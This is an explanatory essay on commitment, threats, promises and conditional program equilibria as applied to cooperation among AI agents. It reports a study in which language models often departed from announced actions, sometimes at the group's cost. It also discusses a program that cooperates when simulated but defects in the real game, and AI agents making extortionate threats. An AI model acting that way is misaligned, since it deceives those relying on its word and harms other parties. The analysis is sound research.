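# Commitments, threats, rewards and contracts as ways to get self-interested agents to cooperate

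## The problem and its vocabulary

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. A standard result is that agents who each pursue their own interest can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached. An agent can change this by binding itself in advance, threatening to punish whoever does not cooperate, offering to reward whoever does, or signing an agreement that some authority will enforce. Much of the vocabulary for these methods dates from the Cold War, when the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options.

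The same problems arise among AI agents because they act for different principals (the people or organisations they serve) and because recent language models often make the selfish choice in one-off dilemmas. Clifton (2020) suggests in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems may be easier to inspect than people and better able to bind themselves, which would change what they can credibly promise or threaten. But an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose if its operator can copy, retrain or rename it between encounters.

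### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff, and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, Row gets one more by defecting. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when they could have got 2 each by both cooperating.

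Understanding the trap does not get the players out of it, and talking does not help much either. If Column announces that it will cooperate and Row believes it, Row learns only that defecting will bring 3. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk, because making it does not change the payoffs or bind anyone.

The game is the usual model of free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. Clifton mentions pollution, the overuse of a common resource, and arms races, where two states would both be better off disarmed but neither wants to disarm alone. Any game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated, is a social dilemma. Players have two motives to defect. Greed is the desire to get 3 instead of 2 when the other player cooperates, and fear is the desire to avoid getting 0 instead of 1 when the other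 defects. A remedy has to deal with both, because even if Row were certain that Column would cooperate, and so had no fear, greed would still be enough to make Row defect.

Chicken has a different shape. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must decide whether to swerve.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

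Neither choice is dominant. Against a driver who swerves, it is better to go straight (5 rather than 0), and against a driver who goes straight, it is much better to swerve (−1 rather than −100). Chicken represents conflicts in which each side wants the other to give way and both dread what happens if neither does. Clifton counts it as a social dilemma under a wider definition that requires only greed or fear. It doesn't meet the narrower definition, which requires both, because going straight is much worse than swerving against someone who will not swerve. With these payoffs, the drivers' joint total is highest, at 4, when exactly one of them yields, but they disagree about which one should.

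### Equilibrium and the empty threat

An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Equilibria matter because, as Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have good reason to do something else, and the prediction would fail.

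The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, both choose at random, each going straight with probability 5/104, a little under 5 per cent. Going straight and swerving then bring the same average payoff (about −0.05), so neither driver gains by changing the odds, and the two crash about once in 430 plays. They may crash more often if they expect different equilibria, each sure that the other will yield.

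Something other than the payoffs may determine who yields. Myerson describes a game similar to Chicken in which two people near a valuable asset each choose to claim it or defer, and both are harmed by the fight if both claim. He treats the equilibrium in which the first player claims and the second defers as a simple model of the first player owning the asset. Two people who care nothing for justice can still follow a shared idea of who owns it, because whoever expects the other to claim does better by deferring. Where no such convention exists, a player may try to settle who yields by announcing what it will do.

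Equilibrium alone is a poor test of whether an announcement should be believed. Suppose that in Chicken, Row chooses first and Column sees the choice before making its own. Beforehand, Column announces that it will go straight whatever Row does. If Row believes this, Row swerves and gets −1 rather than −100, while Column gets 5. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form an equilibrium. But if Row went straight anyway, Column would get −1 by swerving and −100 by going straight. It would swerve, so the equilibrium depends on an empty threat.

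Subgame perfection is the refinement that excludes such cases. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's strategy remains a best reply after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. One checks this by working backwards from the last choice. In the turn-taking version of Chicken, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that Row goes straight and Column swerves. A threat or promise is credible when others have reason to expect the speaker to carry it out, and Column's threat does not meet this condition.

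Clifton concludes that, in a single encounter between rational agents, a target has no reason to give in to a threat that would harm the threatener to carry out, because the threatener would gain nothing by carrying it out after a refusal. Real people do not always behave this way. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, which amounts to carrying out a threat at their own expense after it has failed. Clifton suggests that AI systems might pick up similar habits from training among other agents. I would therefore use subgame perfection to identify which threats need something extra to make them credible, rather than to predict behaviour.

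### Commitment, threat and warning

The missing element is commitment, a step that limits one's own later choices and that others can observe. Schelling gives the example of a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who can see the bet, and who would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, has little choice but to accept that price. The bet helps the buyer because it makes paying a higher price worse for him.

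A commitment of this kind gives a player the same advantage as moving first. In the turn-taking game above, if Column visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window before Row has chosen, Column's declaration becomes credible and Row must swerve.

Throwing away the wheel commits Column to a fixed action, whereas a threat commits a player to a response that depends on what the other player does. According to Schelling (1980) in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the distinguishing feature of a threat is that the speaker undertakes to do something, depending on the other's behaviour, that he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. For example, a union might threaten a costly strike over a few cents an hour. An unconditional commitment to strike would be useless, since the employer would suffer the strike whether or not it raised wages. The union needs a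 binding policy of striking if, and only if, the employer refuses the raise.

People also say "threat" when someone merely points out what he would want to do anyway, which Schelling prefers to call a warning. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning. If he says that he will shoot the trespasser, he is making a threat, since he would presumably rather not. A warning leaves the speaker's incentives unchanged, so he does not need to commit himself to carrying it out, though he may still have trouble convincing the other party that he is telling the truth about those incentives. A warning that is heeded generally spares both sides an outcome that neither wanted.

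Schelling also argues that, contrary to a common belief, a threat can be plausible even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. For example, the driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one. If the other driver believes him, it doesn't matter whose repairs would cost more, because the other driver compares only how yielding and a collision would each affect himself.

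### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response to it, and compellence means forcing an action by a threat. Schelling argues that the two differ in timing and in who has to act first, even though "do not stay" and "leave" mean much the same thing. An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat. This may be enough to deter an attack, because the army can now sit still and the enemy must decide whether to start the fight. To make the enemy withdraw, the army would have to make it impossible for itself to stay put. Schelling suggests setting fire to the grass behind it with the wind blowing towards the enemy.

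For this reason, a compellent threat often takes the form of punishment that begins at once and continues until the other side complies. A man who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" probably won't convince his companion. He is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat, but he then puts himself in danger before he knows whether the threat will work.

### Promises, and who pays when they work

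A promise is a declared policy of benefiting another agent if it does as asked. Schelling distinguishes a promise from the house buyer's bet by who can release the speaker. The bet would be worthless if the seller could cancel it, whereas the recipient of a promise may hold the speaker to it or let him off. Schelling also points out that the legal "right" to be sued helps corporations, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be taken to court.

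In a Prisoner's Dilemma where Row chooses first and Column replies, a binding promise from Column can bring about cooperation. Without the promise, Column's best reply to cooperation is to defect and get 3. Row foresees this and defects, so each gets 1. If Column binds itself to answer cooperation with cooperation, Row can expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Column then gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by defecting but more than the 1 it would get without the promise. Column doesn't also need to threaten to defect if Row defects. It would do so anyway, so announcing it is only a warning. If the two must choose at the same time, both need to be able to make binding promises.

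In other games, a threat works only when combined with a promise. In an example Schelling constructs, Column moves first and would normally pick an option that gives Column 5 and Row 2. Row can threaten to cut Column's 5 to 1, but Column still does not switch, because Row's best reply to the switch would leave Column with nothing. If Row also promises to forgo that reply and accept 4 instead of 5, Column switches because it can now count on getting 4. Schelling notes that a government similarly cannot bring spies or conspirators into the open by threatening relentless pursuit alone, and must also promise immunity to those who come forward.

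A promised reward has to be delivered when the other party does its part, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. Someone who promises 5 where 2 would have been enough therefore loses 3 every time the offer works. But someone who threatens a loss of 100 where 10 would have been enough loses nothing by threatening too much, as long as the target believes the threat and complies.

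That last condition matters because a target may misunderstand the threat, may have already committed itself, or may have tastes that the threatener misjudged. A threat can also harm the wrong person, as when a guard dog fierce enough to stop burglars bites the postman. Schelling models a threat that has a fixed chance P of failing for such reasons. Compliance is worth 1 to the threatener and 0 to the target. Unpunished defiance is worth 0 to the threatener and 1 to the target. Punishment gives the target a payoff of −X and the threatener a payoff of −Y. Suppose the threatener commits itself to punish defiance only with probability π. Defiance then gives the target an expected payoff of (1 − π) − πX, which is negative when π exceeds 1/(1 + X). Any π above that level is enough to deter a target that can be deterred at all, and the threat is worth 1 − P − PπY to the threatener.

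If X and Y are both 9 and the threat fails one time in five, a threat of certain punishment is worth −1 on average, which is worse than making no threat. A threat of an 11 per cent chance of punishment is worth about 0.6. The calculation assumes that a larger threat is no less likely to fail than a smaller one. Schelling grants that this is a special assumption. If some burglars are merely bolder than others, a higher risk of punishment will deter more of them, and the threatener has to weigh that gain against its own losses from the punishments it will end up carrying out.

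## Commitment and what makes it credible

In Chicken, the first driver to visibly throw away the steering wheel gets a payoff of 5, because the other driver then has to swerve. Economists use the term "first-mover advantage" for the gain from choosing first when the other player can see the choice.

In the mixed equilibrium, neither driver can commit and both choose at random. Each goes straight with probability p = 5/104, the value at which swerving (−p on average) and going straight (5(1 − p) − 100p) give the same payoff, about −0.05. Compared with this equilibrium, being the only driver able to commit raises a driver's payoff by about 5 and lowers the other driver's by a little under 1.

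When both drivers can commit, both can end up worse off. If both throw away their wheels, neither can swerve and each gets −100. If each decides about the wheel without seeing what the other does, and they play the mixed equilibrium above when both keep their wheels, the decision about the wheel is itself a game of Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, each driver throws the wheel away about 4.9 per cent of the time and expects about −0.09, compared with −0.05 when neither could commit. They also crash about once in 225 plays instead of once in 430. There are better equilibria in which only one driver commits, but nothing in the game determines which driver that will be.

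Schelling describes the same kind of accident in a negotiation by letter. A binding offer takes effect when its writer signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may have committed themselves to incompatible prices, which prevents a sale. A negotiator who is known to be out of reach may even have an advantage, because the other party cannot deter them with a message.

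### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems might rush into collisions of this kind. He starts with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten another whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect, because the threat makes yielding the better option and the agent gives no weight to whether someone arranged this on purpose. When two such agents meet, whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

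Here, an agent moves "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment before choosing, regardless of which acts earlier in time. An agent that works out in advance what another has committed to is already moving second.

Each agent has a reason to keep learning before it commits, since a commitment made in ignorance may be a bad one. But if it waits, another agent may commit first. Kokotajlo concludes that agents would commit much sooner than would be best for them collectively.

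Finally, hurried commitments may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different splits. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and one has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives about 67 to the party that could use everything and 33 to the other. If each party has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, and each must punish the other for asking too much.

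Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems that see this coming may commit unwisely, because they face pressure to commit before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he thinks AI systems may be more prone to them. Software can make drastic commitments by altering its own code, other agents may find such commitments easier to believe, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against or have little reputation at stake. People also fight and threaten each other where no authority restrains them. Kokotajlo hopes that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be harmless, but he would not count on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

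The most questionable premise is that agents will give in to any commitment they learn about. If an agent predictably refuses to reward commitments made to exploit it, others gain nothing by racing to make them. But this refusal is itself a commitment, and the agent still needs a rule for what counts as exploitation. The two systems in Kokotajlo's example had such rules, and those rules led them to fight.

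The danger also depends on how hard it is to back down. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models two players who simultaneously demand shares of a pie in each round. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player can stick to its demand, or accept what the other's demand leaves and incur a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round.

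Suppose that each player demands 0.6, that the cost of conceding equals the amount conceded, and that another round is worth 0.3 to Column. Conceding would give Column 0.4 minus a cost of 0.2, or 0.2 in total, so Column holds out. If Row had demanded only 0.5, conceding would have given Column 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4, and Column would have conceded. A milder demand therefore weakens the opponent's commitment. In the equilibria Dutta studies, the players always divide the whole pie, though sometimes after a delay. There is no delay if they know each other well enough to renegotiate any plan that both could improve on.

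Dutta's players know each other's payoffs and can change their demands every round, so his result does not cover permanent commitments made without that knowledge. But it suggests that commitments are much less dangerous when the parties can still back out at some loss. For the same reason, a compulsory waiting period, during which parties could withdraw commitments that turned out to clash, might prevent some conflicts. However, each party might then refuse to withdraw in the hope that the other would.

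### What a commitment needs in order to work

For a commitment to work, the other player has to see it before choosing, and reversing it has to be impossible or carry a penalty. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel unseen gains nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash. If the other driver has already thrown away a wheel, neither can swerve and they crash. If the other driver knows there is a spare wheel under the seat, throwing one away has no effect.

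Even governments can neglect the first condition. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of how several powerful AI systems might make credible commitments to one another, mentions the control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to retaliate against a nuclear attack based on sensor readings alone. Such a system is meant to deter an attack, but the Soviet government told outsiders little about it.

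Theorists have disagreed about how clearly the other player must see the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in observing the first move eliminates the first-mover advantage, because a player who is already sure what the other will do treats any sign to the contrary as an error. Suppose both drivers in Chicken expect Row to swerve, and Column's eyesight is slightly unreliable. If Row throws away its wheel, Column assumes it saw wrongly and goes straight anyway. Row foresees this, so it keeps the wheel.

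Bagwell's result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players choose at random, as van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. His game always has such an equilibrium, and when errors are rare, its outcome is close to the outcome with perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment in which people played four versions of a similar game, which differed in how reliably the second player learned of the first player's move. It reports no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Occasional errors therefore seem unlikely to make a commitment useless in practice, at least among people who know the game.

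### Devices and their weak points

The simplest way to commit is to destroy one's other options. Besides the discarded steering wheel, Leskelä gives the examples of a company that makes an irreversible investment in specialised assets and an army that mobilises troops it could not recall without serious harm to itself. Others can easily understand such a step, but it cannot adapt to events that its maker did not foresee. Unusual weather, for instance, has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Schelling adds that a negotiator may get stuck in a position that the other side cannot accept.

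A player can also delegate the decision to someone with less freedom or different incentives. If a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months, the agent can truthfully say that it cannot pay more. Schelling also points out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation in later accident claims. Delegation fails if the other party suspects that the instructions can be changed. It may also achieve little among AI systems, since a delegate as complex as its principal could be just as hard to understand.

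Collateral is money or property that a player forfeits if it breaks its commitment. The collateral has to be worth at least as much as the player would gain by breaking the commitment. Schelling's house buyer, who values the house at $20,000, has a credible limit of $16,000 only if he would have to forfeit at least $4,000 for exceeding it. If he would forfeit only $1,000, he would still rather pay $18,000 for the house and lose the $1,000 than go without the house.

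The commitment can fail if whoever would receive the forfeit agrees to cancel the bet. The seller could offer that person a small sum to do so and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. Since the person would get nothing from a sale at $16,000, they would gain by accepting. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

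A player can make a commitment more credible by staking its reputation on it. A union that negotiates with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others, but an employer with a single plant and a single union cannot make that argument. Reputation works only if outsiders learn both what a player committed to and what it did, so it fails when talks are secret. It also gives little protection when the stakes rise over time. Leskelä notes that an agent may keep its word while little is at stake, whatever it plans to do later. If it could eventually eliminate its rivals, it would have little reason to protect its reputation, because it would have few future dealings.

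Courts can enforce a promise even when the parties will never meet again, but only if some authority has power over both of them. Leskelä cites the standard view in international relations that states find it hard to avoid war indefinitely because nothing reliably binds them to peaceful agreements. The law also does more to make promises credible than threats. For example, a kidnapper could hardly use a legal contract to commit himself to killing his hostages if nobody pays the ransom.

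Cryptography lets agents commit without relying on a court. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, and a smart contract is a program on it that carries out its terms automatically. An agent can put money under the program's control and let others read the conditions. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, are enthusiastic about these tools in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, but they also describe several ways the tools can fail. Whoever decides the order of transactions can read the waiting commitments, simulate their effects, and insert a profitable transaction just before or after them. An agent may also feed a contract false information, or flood the network to keep its rivals' commitments from getting through.

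An AI system may also have difficulty proving that it is running the program it claims to run. If it wants to keep the program private, it could rely on a mediator to vouch for it, but someone could bribe the mediator. A cryptographic proof would avoid this risk, but in 2023 it made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower to run. Watching for cheating and fining whoever is caught needs less computation. However, Sun and colleagues point out that fines don't work when a single act of cheating can bring in far more than the fine, and they mention an exploit of this kind that caused a loss of $20 million.

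AI systems might also be able to commit themselves by letting each other read their programs, but the most capable current systems are large neural networks that even their makers do not fully understand. A system might also have arranged something in its surroundings before the inspection that would let it cheat afterwards. Leskelä considers a much more capable arbitrator that would examine each system and report whether it intends to keep its word, but could not punish it. Such an arbitrator could be very expensive, and greater intelligence might not be enough, since humans still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

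Systems could also build on trust that already exists between some of them. For example, system A might trust B because they share many components, and B might trust C because of their past dealings. A and C could then make agreements through B. Leskelä regards this as a rough sketch, and it works only if there are enough trustworthy links to start with.

Many of these methods require some effort from the party that is meant to believe the commitment. Leskelä infers that AI systems may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because someone who expects to gain from an agreement will help to check it, whereas the target of a threat has good reason to refuse. Crude automatic devices don't require this help, and they suit destructive threats better than complicated agreements, so some threateners can avoid the problem.

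### Announcements with nothing behind them

A player with no commitment device can still announce a move, but how much this cheap talk achieves depends on the game. It achieves little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, a driver who announces "I will swerve" is fairly believable, because a driver who meant to go straight would not want the other to rely on that announcement and go straight too. "I will go straight" is less informative, because a driver who meant to swerve would also gain by being believed, and because both drivers can say it.

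Someone who seems incapable of calculation may have an advantage in making threats credible. Schelling's example is a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. *The Art of Commitment* similarly argues that appearing fully rational and in control does not always help a state deter other states.

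*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act as announced when nothing makes them do so. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six one-shot games in groups of three to five. The prompt explained the rules, stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and told the model to maximise its final payout. The model then chose its action in private. The researchers asked each model five times about each of the possible combinations of announcements and used its most frequent answer.

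On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some departures hurt no one. In one game, each player's reward rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with the player's own effort. If a model has announced an effort of 5 and another player has announced 1, the model gains by cutting its effort to 1, and nobody else loses. On average, models departed 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain by making the group worse off.

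The study's main limitation is that the researchers assigned the models' announcements, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from one of its own, but they did not test this. A model may reasonably give less weight to a statement it did not choose to make, especially when prompted to maximise its payout.

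The overall rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six. A model that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in the two-action games and five times out of six in the six-action games. Its average over the six games would be 66.7 per cent, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The high rates therefore suggest that the announcement had little influence on the choice, and they are weak evidence of any plan to deceive. The models' written reasoning also supports this interpretation. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and found little sign that most models recognised they were breaking a promise. In the game where players contribute tokens to a common pool, however, Qwen3-30B always contributed what it had announced, although keeping all its tokens would have given it a higher payoff.

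People who make their own promises can behave quite differently. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, studied the hold-up problem, in which one party has to invest before the two agree on how to share the proceeds. A student in the role of seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor (about $7) to create 100. If the seller invested, an anonymous buyer proposed how to split the 100. The seller could accept the split or refuse it, in which case both got nothing and the seller lost the 60. A selfish seller would accept any positive offer, so a selfish buyer would offer almost nothing. The seller would foresee this and not invest.

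| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sellers who invested** | 14 of 40 | 21 of 33 | 16 of 30 |
| **Average offer to the seller (kronor)** | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| **Average profit of sellers who invested (kronor)** | −12.86 | −6.43 | 8.75 |

Ten of the sixteen investments in the last column followed a buyer's explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and the buyers kept all ten promises. Threats did much worse. Nine sellers who invested also threatened to refuse any offer below a stated amount. Five of the buyers offered less, and only one of those five sellers carried out the threat. Another accepted 30 after threatening to refuse anything below 80. Even so, more sellers invested when they could send a message than when nobody could. Investment also rose when buyers could write, but by too little to rule out chance.

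Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by supposing that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. A buyer who keeps a promise to share fairly avoids both. A seller who carries out a threat keeps his word but ends up 60 kronor behind the buyer. In their model, α measures how much the seller dislikes being behind, β measures how much the buyer dislikes being ahead, and l is the cost of breaking one's word. Let x be the lowest offer the seller would accept if neither had said anything. When β is below ½, the buyer can credibly promise up to x + l/(1 − 2β), capped at the fair split of 80. The seller can credibly threaten to refuse only offers below x + l/(1 + 2α), with the same cap.

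For example, if α = 1, β = 0.4 and l = 10, then x is about 33. The buyer can credibly promise the full 80, but the seller can credibly threaten to refuse only offers below about 37, which would not cover the investment. A sense of fairness makes the promise more credible and the threat less so. This result depends on the stronger party making the promise and the weaker party making the threat, as they do in this game.

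The experiment produced only ten promises and nine threats, and Ellingsen and Johannesson acknowledge that sellers may have recognized which promises were honest and invested only after those. The two researchers doubt that people can do this from a short written message, but say that settling the matter would take a different experiment. A later experiment, reported in Vanberg's *Why do people keep their promises* (2008), supports the idea that people care about their word. Vanberg tested whether people keep promises only to avoid disappointing the expectations they have raised, and found that this could not account for the effect of promises.

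The buyers and the language models faced different conditions, so the contrast between them does not show that people are more honest than machines. The buyers chose their own words and were free to value fairness, whereas the models were given their announcements and told to maximise their payout. A fair comparison would let the models write their own promises and leave out the instruction to maximise.

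## Conditional commitments between agents that can inspect each other

When both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma must move simultaneously, both need to make binding promises. Each would rather promise to cooperate only if the other has made a matching promise. This is a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other party has committed to. It works only if each party can read the other's commitment.

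In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how computer programs could make commitments of this kind. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, with no court or future dealings to enforce it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against one that always defects.

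Exact matching is brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two slightly different versions of the program defect against each other. Even a renamed variable causes this. To cooperate, the players would have to agree on the whole text beforehand, which is hard for agents from different developers. Analysing unfamiliar code is not easy either. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs received each other's source code, the top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

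### Simulating the opponent, or proving what it will do

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that responds to what the opponent's program does, regardless of how that program is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the other player, and copies the resulting move.

If two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. Every earlier program then copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate. With ε = 0.1, the chain takes nine simulations on average.

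Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. The defecting player earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. That player would have earned 2 by submitting Oesterheld's program too, so defecting earns less when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the defecting player averages 1.1 and the opponent 0.95.

Defecting only some of the time also lowers a rival program's payoff. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability q whenever anyone runs it. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the rival's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q. When ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with q and reaches its maximum of 2 when the rival always cooperates.

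The calculation assumes that the rival behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could distinguish a simulation from the real game could cooperate in simulations, defect in the real game, and get 3 every time. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's program and therefore gives a program no access to its depth in the chain of simulations.

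With three players, each program has to simulate two others. When ε is below 1/2, each simulation then starts more than one new simulation on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always solve this. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3, including themselves, or defect and keep 8, which gains them 5. If one defects, the other can respond by defecting too, which deprives the first of 3, and player 1 can take away 3 more. Deterring defection takes both responses. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 was responding to player 3, so it does not know which of them to punish.

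One solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when the simulations stop. Each simulated program receives a shortened copy of the sequence, so every branch ends within the same number of steps. Player 1 can then see from everyone's earlier moves who defected first.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues, and later Andrew Critch, developed programs that look for a proof instead. One of them, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs up to a given length, cooperates if one shows that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

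When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy's decision to cooperate seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both copies cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that P is provable, so both copies cooperate as long as they can search through long enough proofs.

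DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, provided its proof system proves only true statements. What a program does when it finds no proof also matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pits DupocBot against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

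It is hard to prove things about opaque programs such as large neural networks, whereas simulating them only requires being able to run them. However, developers do not all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his simulating program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other and that the pair is an equilibrium.

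### Fair and unfair agreements

Conditional commitments make many outcomes possible besides equal cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result in 2010 for conditional commitment devices more generally. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

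In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect. Suppose that Column's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time if Row's program always cooperates with it, and always defects if not. Row's program always cooperates with this program and defects against any other. Row then gets 1.2 on average and Column gets 2.4. If either player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

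Column's policy is a threat and not just a warning. If Row had offered equal cooperation, Column could have got 2 by accepting, but its program would have rejected the offer and left Column with 1, even though a person might relent at that point. The same device that protects cooperation against defectors can therefore be used for extortion.

If Row and Column each submit a program that accepts nothing less than 2.4, both defect and get 1. Kokotajlo feared this kind of clash in commitment races. Players who can inspect each other's programs can trust an agreement, but they still have to choose which one to make. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that developers either coordinate on a target in advance or build programs that can accept several fair outcomes. A later section explains safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make the clash itself less harmful.

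### Disclosing information on conditions

Agents may also fail to agree because one of them has private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they fight, whoever wins. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 or 0.3 from fighting. If Country 1 thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the army is strong, it expects 0.55 from offering 0.3 and only 0.3 from offering 0.7, so it makes the low offer. If the army is in fact strong, Country 2 fights, and the war wastes 0.2.

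Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would then launch a sneak attack, which it would not risk without an inspection because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong Country 2 may therefore prefer to keep its secret and fight.

A conditional commitment removes this obstacle. Country 2's program discloses its information only if Country 1's program is committed to making an agreed offer and not attacking the weak point. For example, they could agree that a strong Country 2 receives 0.8 of the territory. Each side would then get 0.1 more than from war.

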